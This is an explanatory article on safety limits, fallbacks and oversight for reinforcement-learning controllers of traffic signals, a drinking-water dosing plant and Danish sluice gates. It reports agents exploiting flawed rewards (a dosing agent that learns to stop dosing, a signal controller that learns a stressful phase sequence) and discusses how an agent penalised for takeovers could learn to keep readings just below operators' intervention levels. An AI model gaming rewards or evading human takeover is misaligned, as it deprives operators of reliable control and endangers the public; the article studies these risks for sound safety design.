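Police officers and technicians can also run an intersection from the cabinet. An input called manual control enable registers traffic as waiting on every detector-controlled movement and stops the timers in the intervals that engineers have marked as variable. The operator ends each of these intervals with an advance button, which does nothing in other intervals. If engineers leave the yellow and clearance intervals out of the variable set, as they should, an officer can lengthen a green for a crowd leaving a stadium but can't skip the yellow after it.

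When the link to the control centre fails, the controller unit switches to backup mode without anyone going to the cabinet, and follows its own clock or a link to other signals. It usually stores a set of time-of-day plans, each with a cycle length, a division of green time between the phases, and an offset that staggers the greens along a street. Most adaptive signals fall back on these plans. The Boston Transportation Department (2024) specifies controllers that can coordinate by clock and keep their stored settings without an internal battery.

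A backup timer detects the lost link. In the ITE draft, engineers list the commands that reset the timer, and if none arrives before it runs out, the unit switches to backup mode. As with the pumping station's heartbeat, the list should contain only commands that the optimiser itself sends. The draft also lets the centre switch off an external control application and check when it last supplied data, which can reveal that the application has stopped sending data.

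Adaptive systems need other reasons to fall back. *Model Systems Engineering Documents for Adaptive Signal Control Technology (ASCT) Systems*, the federal highway agency's sample requirements for cities buying such systems, has the signals stop adapting in any of these cases:

- a detector that the city has named fails, or the number of failed detectors passes a set limit
- a named communications link or the adaptive equipment fails
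- an operator orders it, for one group of signals or for the whole system
- the time-of-day schedule or another control system calls for it
- a traffic condition that the city has defined in advance is present

The city chooses whether a fixed time-of-day plan or "free" operation takes over from the learned controller. In free operation, each junction responds to its own detectors without coordinating with its neighbours. A fixed plan is better when detectors are broken because it doesn't use them, but it divides green time according to the traffic that engineers expected when they wrote it. It also needs the clocks at neighbouring junctions to agree. If one clock drifts by 15 seconds, a group of cars that should reach a green light may reach a red one.

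### A learned controller for one junction in Lemgo

Müller and Sabatelli (2022), in *Safe and Psychologically Pleasant Traffic Signal Control with Reinforcement Learning using Action Masking*, built these limits into the learned controller's choices. They modelled a real junction in Lemgo, north-west Germany, with eight signal phases. One is red in every direction, and none of the other seven gives green to fully conflicting movements. The controller can only pick one of these phases, so it cannot give green to fully conflicting movements.

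A graph then limits the order and timing of the phases. Each phase is a point, each permitted change is an arrow, and a rule sets when each arrow is open. For example, pedestrians must keep their green for at least 10 seconds, and all signals must be red for a few seconds when the green passes from western to northern traffic. A phase must end when it reaches its maximum time. The software masks every phase that has no open arrow leading to it, as the Interstate 24 system does with forbidden speed limits.

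Even with this mask, the controller learned a sequence that drivers would hate. It ended the green for east–west traffic and turned every light red to prepare for north–south traffic. When new cars arrived from the east and west during the required wait of more than six seconds, it gave them the green again, and the north–south drivers had to keep waiting. This broke no safety rule and may even have earned the most reward, so Müller and Sabatelli added a second mask to forbid it.

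They compared three versions in a simulator, using traffic measured at the junction during a typical afternoon rush hour. The first had no mask and relied on a separate layer that replaced illegal choices after the controller made them. They trained each version five times from different random starting points and ran each trained controller ten times. The figures below are averages for the best three of the five training runs.

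| Version | Longest wait for vehicles | Longest wait for pedestrians | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate layer corrects illegal choices | 62.2 s | 14.1 s | −749.1 |
| Mask with safety rules | 53.3 s | 18.7 s | −707.1 |
| Mask with safety rules and rules against stressful behaviour | 58.4 s | 14.8 s | −749.6 |

Masking for safety alone gave the highest reward and the shortest vehicle waits, but pedestrians waited about a third longer. The reward counted a second of pedestrian waiting a quarter as much as a second of vehicle waiting, so the controller learned to favour vehicles. Across five controllers trained with the safety mask from different random starting points, the pedestrian wait ranged from 14.8 to 21.5 seconds, and the controller with the lowest reward had the shortest pedestrian wait. A city would need to test the particular controller it installed, because the method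 and the mask alone don't determine how long pedestrians wait.

Müller and Sabatelli argue that with the mask in place, the controller's choice can go straight to the software that sets the signal colours, without a separate safety layer. That is reasonable as long as engineers have drawn the graph correctly and the masking code runs as intended. The conflict monitor is still needed, because the mask doesn't check which lamps are actually lit.

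*Using Petri Nets as an Integrated Constraint Mechanism for Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Sachweh, Haritz and Liebig, 2024) imposes a similar limit with a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move between states. A pair of lanes needs the single "safe" token to turn green and returns it on turning red, so two conflicting pairs can't be green together. Engineers can check such a net with formal methods much more easily than the neural network it constrains. In simulation, the controller beat signals that served each direction in turn. The net has states for red and green but none for yellow, so a real signal cabinet would have to add it.

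### From the simulator to the street

Chen, Fang and Sadeh (2022) wrote in *The Real Deal*, a review from Carnegie Mellon University, that to their knowledge no city had deployed reinforcement learning to control traffic signals. They blamed a research culture that focused on algorithms and neglected everything else involved in deployment.

One obstacle to using learned controllers at real intersections was detecting traffic. Of the papers covered by an earlier survey, 67% named no source for the traffic data their controllers would need. Real intersections use a mix of sensors with different weaknesses. Wire loops in the road wear out, and cameras lose accuracy at night and in bad weather. Communication was another obstacle. Researchers often assumed that neighbouring junctions could share data without delay, but road agencies complained of weak connections that lost messages. Agencies also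 wanted assurance that a controller would comply with standards, and a way to audit its decisions. Most simulated traffic consisted of identical cars.

The phase mask removes much of the concern about compliance but does little for the other three concerns. A controller that receives a false queue length will still choose a legal phase, but it will base that choice on traffic that isn't there.

The 2022 claim by Chen and colleagues is out of date, and may have been wrong when they made it. Vivacity, a British maker of camera-based traffic sensors, began testing reinforcement learning at live junctions in Greater Manchester in 2020. Müller and Sabatelli planned to move their controller to the real junction in Lemgo.

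A live trial shows that a road authority will let a learned controller run a junction, but it's harder to show that it outperformed the old controller. The side-by-side comparison used on Interstate 24 works poorly at a junction, where the queues depend heavily on which lights turned green. A controller running in the background soon recommends phases for queues that its own choices would have prevented. Engineers therefore have to alternate the controllers by day or week, or compare similar junctions. Each switch between controllers is also a planned interruption, which gives staff practice.

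Pittsburgh uses a model-based alternative called Surtrac, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon developed. Surtrac treats each junction as a scheduling problem. It predicts when groups of vehicles will arrive, searches for a good order in which to serve them, and sends neighbouring junctions a forecast of the traffic coming their way. The search takes safety limits, such as minimum green times, as inputs.

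Surtrac's designers also planned for bad data. According to Chen and colleagues, Surtrac compares counts from detectors at the stop line with counts from detectors further back, and uses the difference to correct queue estimates that are too low. The designers accepted estimates that were too high, because a few extra seconds of green do little harm. Surtrac also sets the walk signal from the predicted length of the phase, to avoid cutting it short.

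If Surtrac holds a green on an empty road, an engineer can compare the queue it predicted with the actual traffic and may find a broken detector. A neural network that maps readings directly to phases produces no prediction to check. Operators can stop both kinds of controller in much the same way, though. The national manual requires any signal in Pittsburgh to have a switch that starts flashing operation, whatever software chooses its phases. If a city has also bought its system to the federal sample requirements, an operator can stop the adaptation for one group of junctions and leave the others running. This is usually a better response to a bad timing decision than flashing operation, which would also remove the coordination and the normal signals.

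### Legal signals and bad control

The conflict monitor is a strong protection against conflicting greens, the worst mistake a learned controller can make, because it doesn't depend on the neural network, the mask or the control centre. But it has no information about queues, and a controller can do a lot of damage with lights that never conflict.

In a hypothetical example, a learned controller gives a side street its minimum green of 7 seconds once every two minutes, and about three cars get through each time. If six cars arrive each minute, 12 join the queue in each cycle and it grows by nine. After ten minutes, 45 cars are waiting in a line about 300 metres long, which may reach back through the previous junction. Every green met the minimum, every yellow was correct, and nothing would have triggered the conflict monitor. A maximum green on the main road might not prevent this, because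 the controller could switch to a turning lane and then back to the main road without serving the side street.

The equipment in a signal cabinet can show normal operation while the junction is blocked. This happens when the controller gives a green light to traffic heading into a street that is already full. Cars stop in the middle of the junction, and the cross traffic can't move when its light turns green.

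The federal sample requirements address these problems with maximum phase times, a list of phases that the system may not skip, detection of queues at chosen places, and detection of repeated greens that fail to clear the waiting vehicles. But they assign most of this work to the adaptive system itself. If a faulty detector hides the queue on a side street, the system's check for side streets that get too little green time may miss it too. The sample requirements also allow a separate system to order the signals back to the stored plan, which gives a city some protection that doesn't depend on the adaptive system. Operators watching cameras can also catch the problem if they notice the queue.

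Emergency vehicles and trains can override a signal's normal plan, which is called preemption. The signal turns green for an approaching fire engine, or lets cars clear the tracks before a train arrives. Caltrans ranks trains first, then boats, fire engines and ambulances, police cars and public transport. Preemption may cut short a walk signal, but not a yellow or the red clearance that follows it. If the request goes directly to the controller unit, a learned controller on another computer cannot block it.

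A green light doesn't immediately free an ambulance stuck behind 45 cars, however, because those cars need time and somewhere to go. A controller that has let the queue build up has therefore already delayed the ambulance. After preemption, the junction typically needs several cycles to recover, and a learned controller takes over with queues that its training may never have included. Of the 160 papers in a survey that Chen and colleagues cite, only three simulated any vehicles other than private ones.

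## Chemical dosing at the Drayton Valley drinking-water plant

In Drayton Valley, a town about 130 kilometres from Edmonton, Alberta, a reinforcement-learning agent now adjusts one of the chemical doses at the drinking-water plant. A wrong dose can take hours to affect the treated water and days to show on the filters, whereas a badly timed traffic signal causes a queue within minutes that an operator can see on a camera. The developers have published the research that led to the agent in detail, but have described the agent itself only briefly.

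### Why the dose is hard to set

The town draws its water from the North Saskatchewan River, which is clear under the ice in winter and turns murky when the snow melts. *Artificial intelligence provides sustainable solutions for clean drinking water in rural community* (Davidson, 2021) reports that the murky water often led to boil-water advisories. The town has since built a new plant that can treat 18 million litres a day.

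The plant first adds a coagulant, a chemical that makes fine particles clump together, then pumps the water through membranes that hold the clumps back. Several times a day it backwashes the membranes, pushing treated water through them in reverse to clean them. Too little coagulant leaves behind organic matter that uses up the chlorine meant for disinfection, while too much can clog the membranes.

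Operators usually choose the coagulant dose with a jar test. They add a different dose to each of several samples of river water and see which ends up clearest. Liu's (2022) University of Alberta master's thesis, *Improving Water Treatment Using Reinforcement Learning*, reports that operators then tend to add extra in case the river gets dirtier before the next test. A controller that reacted faster could save that extra coagulant.

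A learned controller would have to wait to see the effects of changing the coagulant dose. On a small test plant, Liu raised the dose from 0 to 10 millilitres a minute and watched a sensor that tracks organic matter in the filtered water. The reading began to change after about 30 minutes and levelled off after about three hours. Clogging from too much coagulant can take days to appear.

These delays also make the agent hard to supervise. With the test plant's timings, a bad reading at noon reflects doses from roughly 9:00 to 11:30. If the operator takes over at noon and sets the right dose, the reading starts to improve at 12:30 and recovers fully by about 15:00. A limit on the dose works at once, whereas an alarm on water quality goes off only after the plant has been making poor water for some time.

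### A test plant that emptied into the sewer

The University of Alberta's *AI pilot project aims to make water treatment greener, more efficient* announced the project in October 2020. The partners were the university, the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii), the town and ISL Adapt, an offshoot of the engineering firm that designed the new plant. They built a miniature treatment plant inside the real one, fed it the same river water and fitted it with extra sensors. Amii's *ISL Adapt* (2021) explains that all the water it treated went into the sewer, so a bad decision could not affect the town's supply. Adam White, one of the university's researchers, told Davidson that safety and regulatory concerns would rule out such experiments on a real plant.

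Liu's first dosing agent shows why caution was justified. Every three seconds it could raise, lower or keep the dose. Its reward fell as it used more coagulant, and fell further if the filtered water was too cloudy. The trial took place in winter, when the river was clean, and in all five runs the agent learned to stop dosing. That was the best policy for Liu's reward, but the reward left out organic matter, and therefore chlorine, which regulators control strictly. Liu learned how much this mattered from the plant's engineers and operators.

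The first version also wrote to the wrong setting, changing the maximum, M, instead of the requested setpoint, S. The test plant computes the dose as 10 × S/M millilitres a minute, capped at the pump's full rate of 10, so lowering M raised the dose. An upper limit gives no protection if the learned controller can change it.

Liu's second reward added the organic-matter reading. It subtracted at least 5 points whenever cloudiness or organic matter left its acceptable range, and 0.1 points for each millilitre of coagulant per minute. The penalty for running the pump at full rate was therefore only 1 point, so the controller should never have gained by letting either reading leave its range to save coagulant.

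In the first trial, Liu discounted later rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step. At three-second steps, a half-hour delay is 600 steps, and 0.99⁶⁰⁰ is about 0.0024. A 5-point penalty therefore counts for only 0.012 points when the agent chooses the dose, less than the 0.05 points it earns immediately by cutting the dose by half a millilitre. With three-minute steps, the same delay is only 10 steps, and the penalty keeps about 90% of its weight. Liu also stresses how hard it is for the agent to work out which of hundreds of earlier actions caused a change in the water.

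The second agent showed no improvement after ten hours of learning at three-second steps. At three-minute steps its reward rose, but Liu warned that this could be luck or cleaner river water. The tests, each a single run, showed that the software could control the pump, but left open whether an agent could learn to handle a river in flood.

### Predicting the plant without a simulator

The team next studied a simpler task, predicting what the sensors would read. Janjua, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *GVFs in the real world*, had neither an accurate simulator of the plant nor the money to commission one. The Interstate 24 team could let its agents make mistakes in simulated traffic, but here the main resource was the plant's own records. (By October 2023 a separate group at Amii had built a simulator by fitting machine-learning models to data from the main plant.)

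The test plant recorded a set of 480 readings every second, or more than 31 million sets a year. The researchers removed sensors whose values never changed, leaving 185. They gave a neural network the readings from these sensors, a moving average of each as a simple memory, and 14 numbers describing whether the plant was filtering, backwashing or doing something else.

For a given sensor, the network predicted a weighted sum of all future readings:

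G = o₁ + γo₂ + γ²o₃ + …

Here o₁ is the next reading, o₂ the one after it, and so on. With γ at 0.99, the weights add up to 100, and most of the total comes from the next few minutes. A steady pressure reading of 0.55 gives G = 55. When the pressure is going to rise, G rises before it does.

The software can correct the network every second, without waiting for all the future readings it is trying to predict. It adds the latest reading to γ times the network's new prediction and compares the result with the previous prediction. As an invented example, suppose the network predicted 55.0 a second ago, the latest reading is 0.60 and the new prediction is 55.5. Then 0.60 + 0.99 × 55.5 is about 55.5, so the earlier prediction was about half a point too low, and the software adjusts the network's weights slightly to raise it. This method, called temporal-difference learning, is also the basis of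 many reinforcement-learning controllers.

Janjua and colleagues first trained the network offline, going through the stored data many times in random order. They then fed it later data in time order, as if it were running live, and updated it once after each reading. To choose the size of these updates, they held back part of the records and ran a trial of the second stage on it. The updates had to be small enough to preserve what the network learned offline but large enough for it to keep up with changes in the plant.

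In the first tests, the network trained on four days of data from November 2022 and made predictions for the fifth. A frozen version did well, which is unsurprising because the river changes little in a day. The researchers then trained a network on 1–23 November, used the next week to choose the size of the updates, and tested it on 1–7 December. This time they kept one reading in ten, so the network had to predict about 17 minutes ahead. The frozen and updating versions both started far from the correct values for river temperature and membrane pressure, but only the updating version closed the gap.

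This is good evidence that predictions at this plant go out of date within weeks, but weaker evidence about a dosing agent, because the researchers replayed recorded data. Recorded data can fairly test predictions, which don't affect the water, but can't show how a different dose would have changed it. An agent that learns while dosing also affects the data it learns from.

Janjua and colleagues suggested using the predictions in simple if-then rules, such as starting a backwash when predicted pressure passes a threshold. Operators could easily read such a rule, but the network behind the prediction would keep changing, so next month the same rule might start a backwash earlier or later under the same conditions.

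Coblin, Wang and colleagues (2026) returned to the same test plant with more than two years of records in *Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL*. The agent again made predictions without acting. Very small updates worked well on data from a week after the training period, but less well at one and three months. The researchers also built a rough model of the plant from old records, hoping to use it to choose the right update size in advance. The model reproduced drift in general, but not the drift of particular months. Engineers still lack a reliable way to work out from old records how fast an agent should learn once it is running.

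### The agent in the town's plant

Martha White and Adam White, who both worked on the university project, later co-founded RL Core, the company that supplies the dosing agent. RL Core's *Drayton Valley Coagulant Dosing Agent* compares the agent with operators' dosing in 2025, and Alberta Enterprise's *Optimizing Efficiency In Water and Wastewater Management* (2025) lists Drayton Valley among the places using the company's software. Neither account gives the date the agent first dosed the town's water or any conditions a regulator set.

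RL Core's RLTune runs on a computer at the plant and sends setpoints through the existing SCADA system or PLCs, according to the company's *Deployment & Integration*. The ordinary controls can therefore run the pump without it. WaterWorld's *RLCore launches reinforcement learning tool for water system optimization* reported in July 2026 that RLTune learns from a year or two of a plant's records, then keeps adapting while it runs.

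The agent is harder to check than the frozen policy on Interstate 24 because it keeps adapting, so its decision rule can change after engineers have tested it. RL Core describes the product as auditable, but in its accounts of Drayton Valley it doesn't mention saved versions the town could return to, or tests that the agent repeats after it changes.

### Limits, alarms and the off button

At Drayton Valley, the agent changes the coagulant setpoint on its own, within limits that the operators manage. RL Core's *Safety Guardrails* lists the kinds of protection the company generally uses: a permitted range for each setpoint, a cap on how far it can move in one step, limits on the plant's measurements, alarms to operators, and an on-off button labelled "cascade mode". In process control, a loop in cascade takes its setpoint from another controller. Taking the dosing loop out of cascade would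 leave the pump under automatic control, with an operator choosing the dose.

Ganesh Rao, another co-founder, told WaterWorld that operators stay in control because the world isn't ready for a fully autonomous algorithm. Rao gave the example of a football game, when the operator knows that demand will rise but the agent has no information about the game.

How well the cap on each step protects the plant depends on the time between steps. Liu's second agent could change the dose by at most 0.5 millilitres a minute per step, over a range of 10, so it needed at least 20 steps to go from zero to full dose. That would take one minute with three-second steps, too fast for an operator to intervene, but an hour and 40 minutes with five-minute steps. Neither the cap nor the time between steps is public for the agent in the main plant.

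Several other details are missing from the published accounts of Drayton Valley:

- the highest and lowest permitted doses, and who may change them
- the readings that set off an alarm, and how quickly it reaches someone
- the dose the plant uses when the agent stops or loses its connection
- how often operators have taken over, and why
- whether the agent resumes by itself or waits for a person

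RL Core's *General Overview & FAQs* lists lost connections and failed sensors among its topics, but an answer written for all customers wouldn't establish how this plant is set up.

The fallback dose matters most. Stopping the coagulant may have been acceptable on the test plant in winter, but it isn't safe for every plant or season. Idaho's drinking-water rules, in Justia's *Section 58.01.08.300*, require conventional and direct filtration plants to add coagulant whenever they run. The rule wouldn't cover a membrane plant like Drayton Valley's, even in Idaho, but it shows how much some treatment processes depend on the chemical. Holding the agent's last dose would work while the river is steady but fail during a flood. The plant could also return to the latest jar-test result plus the operators' usual extra, as long as someone keeps doing jar tests after the agent takes over.

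The agent saves coagulant partly by cutting that extra dose, which is wasted on most days but protects the water when the river changes and nobody reacts. If the agent fails and the plant keeps its last, leaner dose, the town loses both the fast controller and the extra coagulant that made slower control tolerable.

Unlike operators at a sewage pumping station, operators here can stop the plant for a while. Davidson reports that the new plant came with 2,800 cubic metres of extra storage for treated water. That is a little under four hours' supply at full output, so if the tanks were full, the taps would keep running while staff corrected the dose.

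### What the agent learns when an operator takes over

Martha White told WaterWorld in July 2026 that the agent does not learn directly from what operators do when they take manual control. It learns from them indirectly, because the historical records used in its "warm-up phase" include their past decisions.

If the software treated each takeover as a penalty, the agent could learn to avoid takeovers, perhaps by keeping readings just below the level at which operators step in. The theory of learning under interruption addresses this risk. But if the agent learns nothing from takeovers, it may repeat the mistake when it regains control. An operator who raises the dose before one storm may have to raise it again before the next, unless the agent learns from its own results or someone changes its limits.

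White's statement leaves open what happens to the data recorded during a takeover. The company says RLTune learns continuously from "interactions monitored by the existing HMI", the screens through which operators run the plant. Those interactions could be only the agent's own actions and their results, or they could include the operators' commands. White's statement rules out only direct learning from the operator's decisions, so the agent may still learn how the water responded to a manual dose, which is different from learning to copy the operator.

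This matters because the water responds slowly to a change in dose. Suppose an operator raises the coagulant dose at 10:00 and returns control to the agent at 10:20. The water starts to improve at about 10:30, when the agent may already be lowering the dose. Unless the software keeps track of who chose which dose, the agent could learn that cutting the coagulant made the water cleaner. Leaving out the data from the takeover itself wouldn't prevent this, because the misleading readings arrive afterwards. The software would have to ignore or correctly label several more hours of data, and RL Core hasn't described how it handles them.

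### The reported savings

All the published results come from the supplier and its partners. RL Core reports that the dosing agent cut chemical costs by 13%. Alberta Municipalities' *AI Optimizes Drayton Valley’s Water Operations* gives figures of 13% less chemical use and 15% less water wasted in backwashing, but it calls the project a pilot and says these gains "are possible", not that the plant achieved them over a full year.

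RL Core also reports that the plant's average response time fell from 12 hours to 1 hour, which it calls a 95% reduction. The correct figure is about 92%. The company does not define response time. It probably means the time between a change in the river and a change in the dose, in which case the improvement is plausible, because operators have other work and, as White pointed out, nobody can sit at a terminal changing a dose every five minutes. The treated water would still need time to respond after each change.

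The 13% saving is harder to judge without knowing how RL Core made the comparison. The river water needs far more coagulant in some months than in others, so cleaner water in spring could produce a saving even if the agent had no effect. A fair test would run the agent and the operators' usual method side by side on the same river water, or alternate them over short periods and allow several hours after each switch for the old dose to clear.

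The company's other agent at the plant, which controls backwashing, shows how such a comparison can go wrong. RL Core's *Drayton Valley Backwash Agent* reports a 25% rise in membrane permeability, a measure of how easily water passes through, over ten months of 2025. It compares two sets of membranes at the same plant, which sensibly allows for changes in the river water, but an agent from ISL was running on the comparison set until September. For most of the period, then, the test compared two automated systems, and it gives little evidence of how either one compares with ordinary operation. RL Core puts the cost of new membranes at $3 million about every ten years, so one extra year of use would save about $300,000.

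The source of the 15% saving in backwash water is also unclear. RL Core advertises a 14.6% backwash reduction, but mentions it in the same sentence as its work for EPCOR, the Edmonton utility where its software controls chemicals for treating odours. The two figures may be the same Drayton Valley result, rounded differently, but RL Core's wording doesn't confirm this.

None of these figures measures safety. RL Core says the agent maintains high water quality, but it has published no counts of cloudy-water alarms, no chlorine measurements and no comparison of water quality with and without the agent. A 13% saving is worth having if quality stayed the same, but if part of it came from reducing the operators' safety margin, the important data would be water quality on the worst days of the spring melt, which an annual average can hide.

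### Plants with nobody on site

RL Core's arrangement relies on an operator who can take over at any time. Adam White told Davidson that the system could also serve remote communities that may have no skilled operator to notice fouled filters or contaminated water. An off button is little use without an operator, so the automatic protections have to work until someone arrives.

Regulators faced this problem before learned controllers arrived. The *Ten States Standards*, a set of design standards for waterworks, comes from a board that represents ten US states and Ontario (Minnesota Department of Health, *10 States Standards*), but not Alberta. The 2012 edition (Great Lakes - Upper Mississippi River Board, 2012) includes a policy statement on automated and unattended operation of surface-water plants like Drayton Valley's.

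The Wisconsin Administrative Code sets detailed requirements for unattended plants that treat water for acute contaminants, which can make people ill after brief exposure. These plants need alarms for problems such as power failure, intrusion, failed pumps, failed chemical feeders, and chemical feed above or below the desired range. They also need an operations manual that describes each alarm and the operator's response, and names the primary and secondary responders. RL Core's public material on Drayton Valley contains nothing this specific, though the town may have such a manual.

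If a learned controller sets the dose, a chemical-feed alarm that compares the pump's output with the controller's latest setpoint will detect a broken pump but miss a badly chosen dose, because the pump is still matching the setpoint. The alarm's allowed range therefore has to come from somewhere the controller can't change. Even then, a dose that suits the river in January may be far too low in April and still fall within the range, so the plant also needs an independent check on the filtered water.

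Wisconsin also requires the manual to cover challenge testing of the communication and control systems, in which staff deliberately create a fault to see whether the system responds correctly. To test a dosing agent, they might freeze the reading from the river's cloudiness sensor while the treated water runs to waste, then time how long an alarm takes to reach the person on call.

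## Sluice gates and water pressure in Denmark

At Hvide Sande on Denmark's west coast, 14 gates separate the North Sea from Ringkøbing Fjord, a shallow basin of 290 square kilometres. Six sluice guards take turns operating the gates by mobile phone, according to slides from the local port (Yde, 2023). *Safe and Near-Optimal Gate Control* (Kristjansen, Larsen and colleagues, April 2026) presents a learned controller that could do the same job, though it has run only in simulation.

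### A range of 25 centimetres

Rivers fill Ringkøbing Fjord all year, and the water can drain out only while the sea is lower than the fjord. High water floods homes, and low water dries out birds' nesting sites. The Danish Coastal Authority is responsible for the sluice gates. Its note to parliament, Kystdirektoratet's *Redegørelse for mulighederne for at sikre et stabilt økosystem i Ringkøbing fjord* (2020), warns that even a small change in water level harms birds and low-lying farmland.

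Kristjansen and colleagues, at Aalborg University, turned the authority's informal instructions into three safety requirements:

- The fjord stays between 0 and 25 centimetres above Denmark's official zero level.
- Sea water enters only when the wind is above 8 metres a second, so that salt and fresh water mix. One gate may stay open for fish in calmer weather.
- All gates close when the levels on the two sides differ by more than a metre, because the force could damage them.

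Other aims conflict. Fish need at least one open gate when the two water levels are within 10 centimetres of each other. Boats heading for the nearby lock need the gates shut, because the current through open gates makes steering dangerous. Every gate movement also wears the machinery.

### Relearning on a digital twin

The researchers ruled out learning on the real gates because the controller would have to cause floods to learn which actions lead to them. Mullapudi, Lewis and colleagues (2020) likewise kept their controller in simulation in *Deep reinforcement learning for the real time control of stormwater systems*, calling it imprudent to give a computer that "learns by mistake" control of a real watershed. A strategy learned once would also go out of date as the sea rises, and one covering every possible weather forecast would be too large to learn.

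The Aalborg team therefore built a digital twin, a simulation that engineers update with current measurements and forecasts. To calculate how fast the fjord's level changes, the twin adds the flow through the gates to the flow from the rivers and divides the sum by the fjord's area. The gate flow is K·A·√|Δh|, where A is the open area under water, Δh is the difference between the two levels, and K is a constant. For the rivers, the twin uses the average flow for the calendar month. In January, that flow raises the fjord by about 2.6 centimetres a day when the gates are shut.

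Every ten minutes, or 432 times over a three-day forecast, the controller decides whether to open none, one or all of the gates. It learns by Q-learning, which uses thousands of simulated runs to estimate the total future penalty of each action in each situation. This produces a decision tree that chooses the action with the lowest estimated penalty, given the two water levels, the wind speed and whether a boat is waiting. Learning one tree takes about an hour. A new forecast arrives every six hours, and the controller uses the old tree until the new one is ready. Model predictive control also replans while running, but here the software replaces the whole decision rule up to four times a day, which makes any re-approval after changes difficult.

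The tree does not take the forecast or the time as input, so if the updates stopped, it would keep following a strategy for weather that had already passed. The study describes no alarm for an outdated tree.

The fjord fills slowly enough that people have plenty of time to take over. If the gates shut with the water in the middle of its range, an average January inflow would take almost five days to raise it to the upper limit. Yde puts the inflow during a thaw at up to 27 million cubic metres a day, which would cut this to about 32 hours. Closed gates are therefore a reasonable safe state for a while, as long as someone notices the fault. A guard is present from 7:00 to 18:00 and on call for the rest of the day.

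### A penalty is not a guarantee

The wind and one-metre rules work as safety guards, because the model doesn't offer the controller any action that breaks them. The 25-centimetre range is only a term in the cost that the controller tries to minimise:

cost = 1,000,000 × minutes outside the range + 0.1 × boat-waiting penalty + 20 × gate changes + minutes when fish could have passed but the gates were shut

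The boat penalty grows with the square of the waiting time. One minute outside the range adds the same penalty as 50,000 gate changes, which strongly discourages the controller from leaving it but doesn't prove that it never will. Interreg North Sea's *DCA*, a page from the European programme that supports the work, acknowledges that reinforcement learning gives no safety guarantee. It lists shields as a research topic, and Kristjansen and colleagues leave them for future work.

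A shield is a checker that permits only actions engineers have proved safe in the model. The masks on Interstate 24 and at the Lemgo junction enforce rules about the next action. A shield also blocks an action that is harmless now but would make a later violation unavoidable.

In this invented example, the fjord is at 23.0 centimetres on a January afternoon. In an hour the sea will rise above it and stay there for 24 hours, during which the rivers will add 2.6 centimetres. The fjord must therefore fall to 22.4 centimetres before the sea takes over. Opening all 14 gates lowers it by 0.1 centimetres every ten minutes. A boat is waiting, so the learned strategy would like to shut the gates. The shield checks the three options:

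- **No gates open:** Only five draining periods would remain. The fjord would get down to 22.5 centimetres and later peak at 25.1, so the shield blocks this action.
- **One gate open:** The level would hardly move in ten minutes, so the shield blocks this too.
- **All gates open:** Six draining periods bring the fjord to 22.4 centimetres, just in time. The shield permits this action, and the boat has to wait.

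Ten minutes earlier, the shield would have let the boat through.

Uppaal Stratego, the software behind the gate controller, can already compute such limits for some systems. *SOS* (2019) describes the steps. The software first turns the model into a game between the controller and its surroundings, ignoring probabilities so that an unlikely event counts as much as a likely one. It then finds a set of safe actions for each state, and reinforcement learning chooses among them. *Learning Safe and Optimal Control Strategies for Storm Water Detention Ponds* (2021) used this method for ponds that hold back rainwater. Aalborg researchers have since developed *Uppaal Coshy* (2025), which computes compact shields automatically.

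Interreg North Sea says the challenge at the fjord is to compute the shield. One difficulty is that engineers would have to assume a limit on how long the sea can block the outflow, and the proof would hold only within that limit. If the model allowed the sea to stay high indefinitely, the January inflow would fill the whole 25-centimetre range in about ten days, whatever the gates did, and no state would count as safe.

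Eindhoven University of Technology is trying another formal method on the same gates. Its software generates a supervisor, a set of control rules that meets every requirement in the model by construction, and can turn these rules into PLC code. The method doesn't search for the best strategy or prove that a gate will eventually open after a command. The coastal authority also has to check that the written requirements match what it wants, which takes work because the present instructions leave a lot of room for interpretation.

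### What the simulation showed

Kristjansen and colleagues compared the learned controller with a fixed rule that they wrote with the coastal authority, based on its internal guidelines. They simulated three periods of three days from 2018, with normal, low and high seas, 100 times each with random boat arrivals.

| Sea and controller | Time in safe range | Fjord level, lowest to highest | Fish passage when possible | Gate changes |
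|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, fixed rule | 63.2% | −0.1 to 7.3 cm | 95.7% | 26.2 |
| Normal, learned | 100% | 4.0 to 7.6 cm | 99.1% | 40.3 |
| Low, fixed rule | 82.0% | −0.2 to 14.7 cm | 99.6% | 36.1 |
| Low, learned | 100% | 3.5 to 14.7 cm | 99.5% | 37.4 |
| High, fixed rule | 76.9% | 5.5 to 27.0 cm | 95.6% | 26.4 |
| High, learned | 100% | 6.0 to 17.2 cm | 96.4% | 32.4 |

The longest boat waits averaged about nine minutes under both controllers.

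In normal seas, the fixed rule spent more than a third of the time outside the range, but by a millimetre at most. It drains the fjord until the level reaches zero, so a slight overshoot leaves the water just below the limit until the rivers refill it. Stopping a centimetre earlier would probably have prevented this. The two-centimetre excess in high seas is more serious. The rule can let sea water in until the fjord reaches 25 centimetres, leaving no room for river water.

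The guards plan more carefully than the fixed rule, which uses no forecast. In an example from Yde's slides, they cap the fjord's average level at 15 centimetres and consider the wind forecast for the next three days. They also use combinations of 6, 8, 10 or 12 gates, while the learned controller has only three settings. The study doesn't compare either controller with the guards' decisions, so it shows that a learned controller with a forecast can beat a simple rule without one, but not that it would beat the guards.

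The forecast was also unusually accurate. The researchers trained the controller on the recorded sea levels and wind speeds, adding random errors of up to half a centimetre to the sea levels and half a metre a second to the wind speeds. They then tested it on the same three days without those errors. The controller learned one strategy for each period, so the researchers didn't test relearning every six hours either.

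In another experiment, Kristjansen and colleagues trained 50 controllers for each sea condition at each of six safety penalties, from 10 to 1,000,000. The worst controller spent about 0.55% of the time outside the range, or 24 minutes in three days, and missed it by only millimetres. Almost all the violations occurred with penalties below 1,000, but higher penalties tended to lengthen the boats' waits, which exceeded 40 minutes in the worst cases. The researchers call the choice of weights a political matter.

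### Where the twin and the fjord differ

Even a correct shield would protect the real fjord only to the extent that the model is accurate, and the researchers list several inaccuracies. The model treats the fjord's surface as flat, but strong wind can push the water to one end and make sensor readings differ by 70 centimetres, almost three times the width of the safe range. The guards average the readings from three gauges around the fjord, but a controller that used only one could open the gates in response to the wind.

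The monthly river averages also leave out extreme rain and melting snow. A thaw at Yde's maximum would raise the fjord by about 9.3 centimetres a day, rather than the January average of 2.6. If the gates had to stay shut for a day, the extra 6.7 centimetres would use up most of the 7.8-centimetre margin that the learned controller kept in high seas.

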